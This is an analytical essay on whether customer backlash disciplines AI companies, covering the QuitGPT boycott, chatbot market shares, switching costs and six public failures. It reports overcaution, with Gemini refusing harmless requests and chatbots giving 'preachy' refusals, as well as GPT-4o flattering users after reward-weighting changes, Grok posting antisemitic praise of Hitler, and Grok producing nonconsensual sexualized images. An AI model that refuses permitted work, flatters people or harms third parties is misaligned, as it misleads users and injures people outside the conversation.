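Alberto (2026), in *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, compared the QuitGPT boycott with the size of OpenAI's business. ChatGPT had around 900 million weekly users and 50 million paying subscribers. QuitGPT claimed 2.5 million signatures, equivalent to about 0.3% of weekly users, and some signers may never have been customers.

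Alberto then imagined 10 million people leaving, which was probably far more than had left. If 5% of them had been paying $20 a month, OpenAI would lose $10 million a month. That is $120 million a year, or about 0.4% of its $30 billion revenue target for 2026. Alberto called the loss a rounding error.

But it is better to compare the loss with the value of the contract than with OpenAI's total revenue. In Alberto's scenario, OpenAI loses $120 million a year over a contract worth at most $200 million in total, before subtracting the cost of the work. A boycott too small to notice in OpenAI's accounts could therefore have made the contract, considered alone, a bad deal. OpenAI presumably also hoped for more government work later, and may not have expected a boycott.

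### One, three and six months later

The effects on the two companies look very different over a longer period. The table uses estimates of worldwide web visits from the traffic-tracking firm Similarweb, which the marketing agency Momentic published in *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026). Some of the visit numbers are calculated from the changes that Momentic reports. Each share is a percentage of visits to the seven largest chatbots.

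| Month | ChatGPT visits | ChatGPT share | Claude visits | Claude share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | 6.17 billion | 73.1% | 0.20 billion | 2.3% |
| April 2026 | 5.50 billion | 54.7% | 0.82 billion | 8.2% |
| May 2026 | 5.57 billion | 53.7% | 0.95 billion | 9.2% |
| September 2026 | 5.92 billion | 57.4% | 1.01 billion | 9.8% |
| October 2026 | 6.05 billion | 56.6% | 1.25 billion | 11.7% |

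Visits to Claude more than doubled from 290 million in February to 614 million in March. They kept growing until May and then stayed at about one billion a month through September, so the gains outlasted the controversy. We can't tell from these totals whether the people who joined in March stayed or were replaced by others.

Many appear to have stayed. EMARKETER's *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share* reports that Claude's churn, the rate at which users leave, fell by 20 percentage points. *ChatGPT’s market share slips below 50% for first time* (2026) reports that by June, Claude was keeping users almost as well as ChatGPT.

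ChatGPT's losses are harder to find. Its share of visits fell by almost ten percentage points between January and April, but it had already fallen by almost nine in the three months before January. Its monthly visits stayed between 5.35 billion and 6.17 billion from July 2025 to October 2026, a range wide enough to hide a loss of several hundred million visits. But even if all the visits Claude gained between February and April had come from ChatGPT, ChatGPT would have lost only about 9% of its web visits.

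By late September, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users, about a third more than Alberto's figure for early March. ChatGPT's US web visits in October were 14% higher than a year earlier. ChatGPT might have grown faster without the boycott, but these figures show no sign that OpenAI suffered lasting damage with consumers.

These figures count users and visits, while OpenAI's revenue depends more on subscribers. Cancellations over the Pentagon deal could have cost it money without much effect on web traffic. Subscription revenue from Claude's app rose 28% on February 27 and another 25% the next day, so some of its new users were willing to pay.

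The boycott may also have helped Anthropic more than it hurt OpenAI. Few people outside the technology industry had paid much attention to Claude before the dispute, which put Anthropic on the news for refusing a government demand. But the data can't separate the dispute's effect from the effects of Anthropic's recent model releases and its Super Bowl advertisements in February, which raised Claude's daily users by 11%, according to EMARKETER.

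### Anger at a contract and dissatisfaction with a chatbot

The users who deleted ChatGPT on Saturday objected to whom OpenAI would work for and what its customer might do with the technology. As far as ordinary users could tell, ChatGPT itself behaved the same as it had on Thursday. The boycott is therefore only indirect evidence of how customers respond to choices about model behavior, such as training a model to flatter people or refuse requests.

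Some customers did leave, which complicates the idea that customers ignore harm to third parties. An American might fear being spied on, but most of the people at risk from automated weapons live in other countries.

Conditions for a protest were also unusually good. People could explain the complaint in one sentence. A competitor had just publicly refused the same customer's terms, and anyone could try its similar product for free within minutes. None of these conditions held when OpenAI shortened its tests of o3.

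Partisan politics probably also explains some of the response. QuitGPT's earlier complaints concerned President Trump and immigration enforcement. US downloads of Google's Gemini app rose by 9% during the protest, even though Google had held its own Pentagon AI contract since 2025. This suggests that people weren't simply punishing companies for military work. The public seems to have been angry mainly at the company that appeared to profit from Anthropic's refusal.

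Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT* (2026) distinguishes people with ethical or political objections from those who simply find ChatGPT wordy, sycophantic or too fond of disclaimers. It gives no numbers for either group. A user may also have left for both reasons, if ChatGPT's style had annoyed them for months and the Pentagon deal then prompted them to leave.

Much of ChatGPT's longer decline in market share came before the contract, so the decline can't be mainly a protest against it. ChatGPT's share of the mobile app market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later, according to Apptopia data in Fortune (2026). Over the same year, Gemini rose from 14.7% to 25.2%, and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, rose from 1.6% to 15.2%. Gemini also took most of the web share that ChatGPT lost, according to Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026). Gemini's main advantage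 was its integration into Google's other products, and Google had taken no prominent part in the dispute.

### How concentrated the market is

Customers can put more pressure on a company when they have good alternatives. Whether ChatGPT still dominates the consumer market depends heavily on whether one counts users or sessions. Sensor Tower (2026) estimates how many different people use each chatbot through its app or website, and Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) reports the resulting shares for the end of May. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports a count of sessions by the research firm Graphite.

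| What the share measures | Date | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People using the app or website | End of May 2026 | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% |
| App and web sessions, six chatbots | September 2026 | Over 81% | Under 10% | Under 10% |
| Web visits worldwide, seven chatbots | October 2026 | 56.6% | 24.7% | 11.7% |
| Web visits in the US, seven chatbots | October 2026 | 62.9% | 16.5% | 14.8% |

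The session count differs so much from the others mainly because people open ChatGPT's app very often. Graphite estimated 61 billion ChatGPT sessions in September, about ten times the number of visits to ChatGPT's website that month. Someone who opens ChatGPT ten times a day and Gemini once a week counts once for each in the first row, but almost entirely as a ChatGPT user in the second.

Web visits to the seven chatbots became less concentrated between October 2025 and October 2026. Economists often measure concentration by summing the squares of the companies' percentage shares, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly. This index fell from about 5,600 to about 4,000, which is the level for two and a half companies of equal size.

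Web visits leave out much of the market, including mobile apps and chatbots built into other products, such as Gemini in Google's office software and Microsoft's Copilot in Windows. *How people are using GenAI chatbots* (2026), an analysis from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, adds that Similarweb's figures are estimates from a panel of internet users, which may be biased.

Businesses seem to have made different choices from consumers. Alberto reports that Anthropic's share of business spending on language models rose from 12% in 2023 to 40%, while OpenAI's fell from 50% to 27%. Alberto gives no source, but the figures match a December 2025 report by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. The report may well be right about the direction of change, but Menlo Ventures benefits if other businesses believe that Anthropic is winning.

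Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, measured business use without a survey. They mainly used data from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send requests to hundreds of models through one account. During 2025, the leading AI company on OpenRouter usually accounted for 25% to 50% of the tokens used. Anthropic, Google and xAI each ranked first at some point.

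Use was more concentrated within particular tasks. The index described above was between 3,000 and 5,000 in programming, health and marketing, and close to 8,000 in translation. A business that wants a translation model may therefore see fewer good alternatives than the overall figures suggest.

OpenRouter's customers are mostly young companies that build apps. The data don't include a bank that buys models directly from OpenAI or through Microsoft's cloud, so these shares don't represent the whole business market.

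### What it costs a consumer to leave

Someone who switches to a new chatbot after two years with ChatGPT may have to explain again a child's allergies, the state of a half-written novel and how they like questions answered. Their old conversations stay with the old provider unless they export them, and they also have to get used to a different interface and writing style.

Anthropic tried to make switching easier with a tool for importing memory. The user asks the old chatbot to write out what it remembers, then pastes the result into Claude. Lee suggests the feature may have helped Claude win paying subscribers during the boycott. The method also makes leaving Claude easier, since any rival can offer the same tool.

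Bundling makes it harder for customers to leave. Gemini comes with Android phones and Google's office software, and Copilot comes with Microsoft's. Someone who dislikes how Gemini behaves can ignore it, but Google keeps the rest of that person's business. The OECD analysis suggests that employers pay for many Copilot subscriptions. A dissatisfied user whose employer pays can complain to the IT department but can't move the employer's spending to a competitor.

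Alberto reports that one in five chatbot users had more than one chatbot app installed, up from one in twenty at the end of 2023.

This kind of multi-homing is much more common among Claude's users than ChatGPT's. Salience (2026), a marketing agency, relays Similarweb estimates that 494 million people use ChatGPT, 310 million use Gemini and 86 million use Claude, while 29 million use all three. So about a third of Claude's users also use the other two, compared with 6% of ChatGPT's. Many others use two of the three. But a large share of ChatGPT's users may never have tried a rival, and so may not realize that their chatbot flatters them unusually often.

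### What it costs a business to leave

Consider an insurer that uses Claude to sort claims. On paper, switching to GPT is easy, because a programmer can redirect requests by changing a few lines of code. The insurer would then have to do several slower things:

1. Rewrite its prompts, which its staff adjusted over months to suit Claude.
2. Run thousands of old claims through the new model and check where its decisions differ.
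3. Have its security team and lawyers approve the new supplier and where it stores data.
4. Wait for its existing contract to end, or pay for capacity that it no longer uses.

The Pentagon faced similar difficulties when it dropped Claude. President Trump gave it six months to stop using Anthropic's products, even though the Pentagon had an obvious reason to hurry and OpenAI was ready to supply a replacement.

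Switching takes the most work for careful customers. A company that tests its models thoroughly has a better chance of finding a hidden failure, but it also has more testing to repeat if it leaves. A company that tests little can switch in an afternoon but may never find a reason to.

Intermediaries make switching easier. OpenRouter provides one interface and one bill for many models, and can send a request to a second model if the first fails. By the end of 2025, a business could also buy Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so a customer of one of these clouds might not need a new contract or a full security review to switch to Claude.

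Developers also replace their models every few months, which is a good time for a business to compare rivals because it has to redo much of its testing even if it stays with the same supplier. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, most customers using its previous model on OpenRouter upgraded within the same family of models, although rivals were available through the same account. Use of the previous model fell almost exactly as much as use of the new one rose, and use of the main models from OpenAI and Google barely changed.

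A customer that uses several models may still get them all from one company. Demirer and colleagues also studied customers of Microsoft's Azure cloud and found that the share using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to nearly 50% in mid-2025, but OpenAI's were the only widely used models on Azure at that time. A firm that used a large OpenAI model for hard tasks and a small one for easy tasks would count as multi-homing, although it depended entirely on OpenAI. Most firms that used several models sent more than 90% of their requests to one of them.

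Evidence from apps is similarly ambiguous. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin 2025), an early version of the same research, found that popular coding and chat apps on OpenRouter used a mix of models from several companies. That could mean that each user switched between models, or that different users of the same app had different favorites. Only users who switched between models would find it easy to leave a company.

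### What makes customers change models

Price matters, but it is often not decisive. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25. Gemini also scored higher on a coding test, with 72.9% to Claude's 60.4%. Customers on OpenRouter still used Claude more. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have had strengths that the test did not measure, a better brand, or a closer fit with coding tools.

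Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are a larger-scale example. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost almost 90% less than closed models with similar scores on capability tests. Yet open models accounted for only about a quarter of tokens on OpenRouter in December 2025. Customers may prefer closed models because the models work better in practice, or because customers trust the companies behind them more with their data. If trust explains part of the gap, it is worth a lot of money, but the study can't separate the effect of trust from that of quality.

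The same research estimates that when a host cuts its price by 1%, its use rises by about 1.1%. This estimate comes from comparing companies that host the same open model, so it covers customers choosing between nearly identical products. OpenRouter's software also makes some of those choices automatically, partly based on price. The estimate is therefore a poor guide to how many customers would leave OpenAI for Anthropic over a price difference, let alone over a safety problem.

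Better models attract customers quickly. Use of a successful new model on OpenRouter usually jumps on release and levels off within a few weeks. None of the ten most popular models of December 2025 had existed in February. Anthropic's share peaked at about 50% early in the year, and Google's passed 40% by midyear. In late August, xAI took customers from both with a fast, cheap model for programmers.

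Most customers don't need the most capable model. Programmers tended to use models close to the best available, while people who wanted translation or role-play used much weaker ones. If a developer delays its best model for further safety testing, it probably risks losing programmers first and may lose few of its translation customers.

Reliability is harder to assess from these data. Customers slightly preferred hosts that responded faster, with a 10% longer wait associated with about 1% less use. OpenRouter publishes how often each model is available, but the main regressions don't include this. They also don't measure whether answers are accurate, which is the kind of reliability that would matter to a law firm worried about invented citations.

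The regressions include price, speed, delay and the amount of text a model can handle at once, but not safety, so they can't show how much customers care about it. OpenRouter lists how long each host keeps customers' data, so researchers could test whether businesses pay more for hosts that delete it. That test would measure only customers' concern for their own safety.

Some of this research comes from people with ties to AI companies. Staff at OpenRouter and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, wrote *State of AI* (2026). It covers 100 trillion tokens of use and calls OpenRouter's customers a representative cross-section, but Demirer and colleagues describe the same customers as disproportionately young startups and programmers. Two members of Demirer's team work at Microsoft, which has a large stake in OpenAI, and another is affiliated with Amazon, which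 has a large stake in Anthropic. However, their main data come from public pages that others can check, whereas readers of an investor's survey have to trust its choice of respondents.

Claude's growth in 2026 allows a rough comparison between the effects of a public controversy and of ordinary product improvements. In March, after the Pentagon dispute, Claude gained 324 million monthly web visits. In October it gained another 241 million. There was no comparable controversy then, but three new models had been released since late September. Momentic cautions that the data can't link the October rise to any one release. If new models caused most of it, Anthropic gained about three-quarters as many visits from routine product work as it did in the month of the boycott, and it can release new models several times a year.

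## What companies changed after public backlash

The QuitGPT boycott was about a contract, so it is weak evidence of what a company does when people object to its model. The six cases below are more direct evidence.

| Case | Who bore the harm | Time to the first main change | What the company did | Did it last? | Who else was pressing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini draws historically inaccurate people (February 2024) | Users who wanted accurate pictures | Days | Google paused images of people | For six months, until a new image model was ready | Mainly commentators |
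| GPT-4o flatters users (April 2025) | Users | Three days after full release | OpenAI restored the earlier version and promised new tests | The bad update did not return, but GPT-4o kept a people-pleasing reputation | Nobody prominent |
| Grok praises Hitler (July 2025) | Jewish people and others it insulted | Under a day | xAI paused replies and removed old instructions | Only partly | Türkiye and Poland, mostly over other posts |
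| GPT-4o disappears (August 2025) | Users who relied on it | Days | OpenAI brought it back for subscribers | For six months | Nobody prominent |
| Meta's rules allow romantic chat with children (August 2025) | Children | Before the story came out | Meta deleted the passages, then limited teenagers' chatbots | Yes, with tighter limits in January 2026 | Senators and state attorneys general |
| Grok undresses real people (January 2026) | Mostly women and children in other people's photos | About 12 days after complaints began | X restricted Grok's public account | Only partly | Regulators in several countries, and Apple |

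Companies made changes fastest when they could undo something they had just done. The slowest change involved a feature that mostly harmed people who had no dealings with the company, and that some of its customers wanted.

### Undoing a bad update

OpenAI's account of the flattering GPT-4o update explains how relying on customers' approval can lead a developer to make a model worse. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI uses separate signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. OpenAI thinks that adding a new signal from users' ratings, combined with several other changes that had each looked good on its own, weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

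In a hypothetical example, the main signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give them 5 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total and users' ratings for the rest, the frank answer scores higher, 7.4 to 6.6. If the main signal counts for only 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8. In this way, a change in weighting can make a model start to flatter people although nobody decided that it should.

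OpenAI's checks before release missed the model's sycophancy. Its staff had discussed the risk for some time, but none of the tests it used to decide whether to launch a model measured it. The automated tests and the A/B test generally looked good, and the only sign of a problem was that some expert testers felt uneasy about the model.

The update reached all users on a Friday. Based on what it had seen by Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

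Users approved of the update in a test but objected to it in public. One possible reason is that a thumbs-up rates a single answer, and flattery that pleases someone once may annoy them after a few days. People can also judge flattery more critically when they see it in a screenshot of someone else's conversation. Or the users who complained may not have been the ones who approved. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a tiny fraction of them could fill social media with complaints. The withdrawal therefore doesn't prove that most users disliked the update.

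OpenAI promised to do more than restore the old version. It said it would:

- test for sycophancy before each release;
- treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if A/B tests look good;
- sometimes let volunteers try a model early and comment on it;
- announce small updates as well as large ones.

If OpenAI kept these promises, a few days of embarrassment led it to look for problems that ordinary users might not notice. That would be the best result for market discipline among the six cases. Outsiders could see the old version return within a day, but they mostly have to take OpenAI's word for how it weighs its testers' doubts.

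After the backlash, OpenAI removed GPT-4o's excessive flattery, but the restored version still flattered users to a degree that many enjoyed, which is roughly what the experiments on sycophancy would predict. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes GPT-4o as known for a complacent, people-pleasing style.

xAI reversed its own bad update even faster. Over the July 4 weekend in 2025, the company told Grok in its published instructions to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", according to Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*. On July 8, Grok praised Hitler in public posts on X, the social network that xAI owns. xAI blamed a code change from late the previous evening, which had accidentally brought back some old instructions. The change was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's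 *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI paused Grok's replies, removed the old code and published the new standing instructions.

Public embarrassment is a better explanation for such a fast response than pressure from regulators, who had little to do with it. Poland complained to the European Commission about Grok's remarks on Polish politicians, and Turkey blocked some content after Grok insulted President Erdoğan, according to Maginative. But the Commission did not ask X about the antisemitic posts until September 19, IT-Online reports. The company also had little reason to delay, because the fix was cheap and hardly any paying customers wanted a chatbot that called itself MechaHitler.

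The July apology was also xAI's second in two months. In May, Grok had denied the Holocaust and repeatedly brought up "white genocide" in South Africa. That time, xAI blamed an unauthorized change and also published Grok's standing instructions, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). It also promised constant monitoring. Publishing the instructions lets outsiders check them, but the instructions xAI blamed in July had come in through separate code.

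Grok's problems with antisemitism continued after the July fix. In November 2025, it wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz had been for disinfection. In January 2026, the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, found that Grok still failed to detect and counter antisemitic material, according to OECD's *ADL Finds xAI's Grok Chatbot Fails to Detect and Counters Antisemitism* (2026). The July fix may still have stopped Grok from volunteering praise for Hitler, which is a different fault from failing to challenge a bigoted user.

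The scandal doesn't seem to have hurt xAI's business much. The company released its next model on schedule the day after the posts, and within a week the US Department of Defense had announced a contract with it worth up to $200 million. Grok's share of the mobile chatbot market grew about tenfold between January 2025 and January 2026. It might have grown faster without the scandal, but with these results xAI would have had little commercial reason to rebuild its testing.

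### When users want the riskier model

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Many people who relied on GPT-4o were furious. OpenAI later said GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o included reducing unhealthy emotional reliance.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o from the nine days around the change. About 27% expressed emotional attachment to the model, such as treating it as a friend, and 13% described depending on it, mostly for work. One student told Sam Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend." Posts also objected to losing the choice of model. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they describe a committed group rather than ChatGPT's users in general.

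OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days of the backlash. In the post announcing GPT-4o's final retirement, OpenAI (2026) said that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work and had preferred the model's warmth. It added that their feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users choose a friendlier tone.

Hirschman's theory helps explain why these customers protested so loudly. Someone tired of ChatGPT in general can switch to Claude or Gemini, but no rival sold GPT-4o, so the protesters had a strong reason to complain and no very satisfactory alternative.

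Bringing GPT-4o back did not obviously make users less safe. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal, which makes their attachment a safety concern. On that view, OpenAI yielded to the attachment it was trying to reduce. But suddenly removing a model that people use for emotional support can also hurt them. Retiring it more slowly, with proper notice, may well have been safer than keeping it forever or removing it without warning.

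OpenAI gave GPT-4o back to subscribers, but they couldn't always use it in the conversations where its warmth mattered most to them. In September 2025, ChatGPT began switching some sensitive or emotional conversations to another model, regardless of which model the user had picked. Wu (2026) found in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that about 8% of interpretable #keep4o posts over eight months were mainly about interventions like this one, which many users felt had made the model worse.

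Legal pressure may explain the switching system better than reputation does. OpenAI announced it on September 2, a week after the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued the company over his conversations with ChatGPT. The customers who complained most loudly wanted OpenAI to do the opposite.

OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, with about two weeks' notice. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users were choosing the model each day by then. That figure understates the model's popularity because free users couldn't choose it. If the 0.1% refers to ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users, it equals about 900,000 people, or just under 2% of subscribers. If it refers to daily users, the number is smaller.

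The February protest drew more posts on X than the August one, but OpenAI didn't reverse its decision. This suggests that OpenAI cared less about the volume of complaints than about how many customers it might upset. In August, it had taken the model away from nearly everyone at once. By February, most users had moved to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had made warmer partly to satisfy them.

Backlash can push companies to be less cautious in other ways too. Google's Gemini drew racially diverse Nazi-era soldiers because Google had tuned it to show a range of people and hadn't accounted for requests where that made no sense. Google also admitted that the model had become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. The company brought back images of people in August 2024, at first only for paying users. The episode became a standard example of overly politically correct AI, and xAI marketed Grok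 as the alternative. The instruction that preceded Grok's antisemitic posts was a selling point for customers who wanted that alternative.

When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, it said it was working to reduce unnecessary refusals and "overly cautious or preachy responses". Fewer pointless refusals are an improvement, but public complaints give a developer much better information about excessive caution than about too little caution. A user who gets a lecture in reply to an innocent question can see the fault at once and post a screenshot, but nobody can do the same for a scam that a refusal prevented.

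### When regulators and app stores were also pressing

In early January 2026, people used a new image-editing feature in Grok to undress women and children in photographs and posted the results on X. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) cites an estimate of 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* gives a lower estimate of at least 1.8 million images of women in nine days.

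Pressure built up as follows:

- By January 3, complaints were pouring in, and Grok's account had admitted to "lapses in safeguards", according to Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*.
- On January 5, Britain's communications regulator contacted X, as Ofcom (2026) recounts.
- Later that week, X limited Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers.
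- On January 12, Ofcom opened a formal investigation. A nationwide restriction on Grok took effect in Malaysia the same day, according to Daily Sabah's *UK's Ofcom probes X over Grok's sexualized AI images*.
- On January 14, California disclosed an investigation. Within hours, X announced much broader restrictions, according to Tech Digest's *Grok AI Blocks Sexualised Images of Real People as Regulatory Pressure Mounts*.
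- On January 26, the European Commission opened its own investigation.

Ordinary market discipline was unlikely to work well here because the people in the photographs were third parties, and the customers who used the tool to undress them digitally got what they asked for. Limiting the tool to subscribers reduced the number of people who could abuse it and made abusers easier to identify, but it also made it a paid feature.

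The wording of X's January 14 restrictions suggests that the law influenced them. X said it had stopped Grok's public account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for all users. But it blocked the generation of such pictures only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", according to Newswav. A company that mainly feared disgusting its customers would have had no reason to limit the block by country, since people in countries without such a law can be disgusted too. The worldwide restriction on editing fits reputational pressure better, though pressure from Apple may also explain it.

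Three US senators urged Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. They warned that inaction would undermine the companies' claims, "in public and in court", that their stores are safer than direct downloads, according to Senator Wyden's office. Apple then privately threatened to remove Grok. Apple decided that X had largely fixed its violations, but Apple rejected an update to the separate Grok app, MacTech (2026) reports. It approved only a later version, according to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*.

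Apple's threat to remove Grok from the App Store was commercial pressure, because a chatbot removed from the store loses access to new iPhone customers. The threat didn't depend on those customers objecting to what Grok did. Apple could also inspect a fix and refuse it, which no individual subscriber could do. But Apple acted while senators were writing to it about the law and its own reputation, so the case isn't evidence that an app store would have done the same without that pressure. The threat was also secret until April, so other developers could not learn from it at the time.

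The pressure produced only a partial fix. On the morning of January 15, people in Britain, France and Belgium could reportedly still use Grok to create pictures of real people in swimwear, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes a test in which nine reporters told Grok that the people in their photographs did not consent. Grok produced sexualized images for 45 of 55 prompts, and for 29 of 43 in a later round, according to Particle.news' *New Tests Find Musk's Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images*. With so few prompts, the fall from 82% to 67% could easily be chance. Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused comparable requests.

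Grok's public account had stopped producing the earlier flood of sexualized images, the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* notes, but the private chatbot still produced them. Concern for its reputation could explain why X fixed only the part that everyone could see, but so could British law, which put the most pressure on that part. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom could investigate illegal images that people shared on X but not their creation by the standalone Grok service.

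Five months after X's promises, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that such images were still on the service. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, but by October 14, nine months after opening the case, it had not made a provisional finding, so any effect British law had on X in January came from the threat of a penalty.

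In August 2025, the Reuters journalist Jeff Horwitz revealed an internal Meta document whose rules allowed the company's chatbots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, but said that the examples in it were mistakes and that it had removed them after Reuters asked about them.

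Meta changed its written rules before the public knew they existed, and before any customer could leave. Of the six cases, this is the clearest example of a company acting on an *expected* backlash. But deleting the permissive passages took almost no effort and didn't by itself change how the chatbots behaved. Four months earlier, The Wall Street Journal had reported that Meta's chatbots engaged in sexual role-play with accounts registered to minors. Meta restricted some of that behavior but left the passages in its rules.

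Meta changed the product after politicians intervened. Senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation the day after the story, and 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies on August 25. Four days later, Meta said it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide, eating disorders or potentially inappropriate romance with teenagers, and would limit which AI characters they could use. In January 2026, shortly before a trial in New Mexico over child safety on its platforms, Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to those characters altogether.

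Meta might have made these changes anyway, since few companies want to be known for chatbots that flirt with children. But its chatbots are free and built into Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook, so worried parents had no chatbot subscription to cancel, though a state attorney general could still sue.

### How long attention lasts

Public attention to bad news usually rises fast and then fades. *Tracking the Temporal Dynamics of News Coverage of Catastrophic and Violent Events* (2026) followed coverage for up to 30 days after events and found that it surged rapidly, then declined gradually. AI scandals are much less serious than most of those events, so coverage of them may fade sooner. If a fix takes longer than the attention lasts, a company can promise it while people are watching and skimp on it afterwards.

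There is usable data on attention for two of the six cases.

| Episode | Measure of attention | How it developed | Time to the first fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | 34 news reports and responses in a public database | About four-fifths in the first two clusters, apparently over two days | Under a day |
| Removal of GPT-4o, August 2025 | Posts on X with #keep4o | A sharp peak, then smaller revivals | Days |
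| Retirement of GPT-4o, February 2026 | Posts on X with #keep4o | The highest level in eight months, then a gradual decline | OpenAI did not reverse the decision |

The Grok reports come from the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1146*. The second cluster on its timeline begins with an NPR story from July 9, the day after the posts, and the last entry covers xAI's explanation a few days later. Volunteers and editors choose what goes into the database, so the number of reports is only a rough measure of how long newspapers kept writing about the scandal. xAI had switched off Grok's replies before most of these reports appeared, so news coverage could have influenced its apology and later promises more than its decision to stop the posts.

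Wu collected 61,846 original posts about GPT-4o from August 2025 to March 2026. Posting rose again when OpenAI confirmed it was switching models in mid-conversation, when it announced the model's retirement, and when it retired the model. Eight months is far longer than the usual news cycle. But the posts came from only 6,270 accounts, which wrote about ten each, and the average post had about 945 views. If every account belonged to a different subscriber, they would make up about one subscriber in 8,000. So a persistent group can sustain attention to an issue for months without much effect on the company's income.

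The complaints seem to have been fairly stable, at least at first. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) measured how Reddit users' perceptions changed after new models came out. For GPT-5, the changes in the first nine days correlated at 0.78 with those over a period about five times as long. The first week's complaints therefore give a company a reasonable idea of what users will still dislike a month later.

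Grok's undressing feature stayed in the news for a different reason. X left the problem partly unfixed, and other institutions kept taking actions that made news. There were investigations in January, a journalists' test in February, Apple's letter in April, another report in June and an update from Ofcom in October. No comparable count of articles exists for this case, so coverage may have fallen sharply between those dates. But if attention had faded within days, as it apparently did after the antisemitic posts, it would have been gone before X introduced its main restrictions on January 14.

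Undoing an update takes a day or two, so a company can easily do it while people are still angry. Building a new test for sycophancy or retraining an image model may take months. By then, the company's own staff, a regulator or a large customer may be the only ones still checking.

A fall in coverage doesn't show that the behavior has stopped. After a famous scandal, journalists look harder for similar failures and find more of them, even if the true number has fallen. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) models AI incidents somewhat as epidemiologists model cases of a disease, using Google searches to separate real changes in risk from bursts of reporting caused by public attention. It also allows for delay, since databases tend to record incidents by the date of the report, which can be days or months after the event.

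### Failures that never became scandals

The company changed something in all six cases. The list includes only cases in which somebody exposed the behavior and many people objected, so it can't show how often companies leave hidden failures uncorrected.

Suppose AI companies have 200 serious failures in a year, of which 20 become public and 180 stay hidden. The companies correct 16 of the public ones, or 80%. They might also correct 150 of the hidden ones because their staff are conscientious, or only 10 because nobody is pushing them. They would have corrected 83% of all failures in the first case and 13% in the second, but a list of scandals would show 80% in both.

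The list is also a poor sample of public failures. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* took its data from the AI Incident Database in October 2025, when the database held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports, an average of between four and five reports per incident. Grok's praise for Hitler had 34 reports, while an entry about small changes that let false claims about COVID-19 and voting get past Facebook's fact checks had one. The Facebook failure could have misled many more people, but it is hard to describe in a headline.

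Grok is probably overrepresented for a similar reason. It answers people in public on X, where anyone can see a shocking reply, while an equally bad ChatGPT answer stays private unless the user shares it. Two of the six cases involve Grok, but that doesn't show how much worse its failures are than those of chatbots people mostly use in private. The journalists' side-by-side test is much better evidence on nonconsensual images, because they gave similar requests to several companies' systems.

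The selection problem can also make market discipline look weaker than it is. If a company fears a scandal, finds a problem in testing and fixes it before release, there is nothing to report. In April 2025, OpenAI released its flattering update despite its expert testers' concerns. If it had acted on those concerns, one of the better-known examples of backlash would not exist. Nobody outside the companies knows how many problems have been fixed this way before release.

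While investigating X, Ofcom found that the platform had shown age-restricted pornography to users who had not proved they were adults, though only under specific conditions. This failure would probably have stayed hidden without the investigation. It was not directly related to the reports about Grok, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). X corrected the problem as soon as Ofcom raised it.

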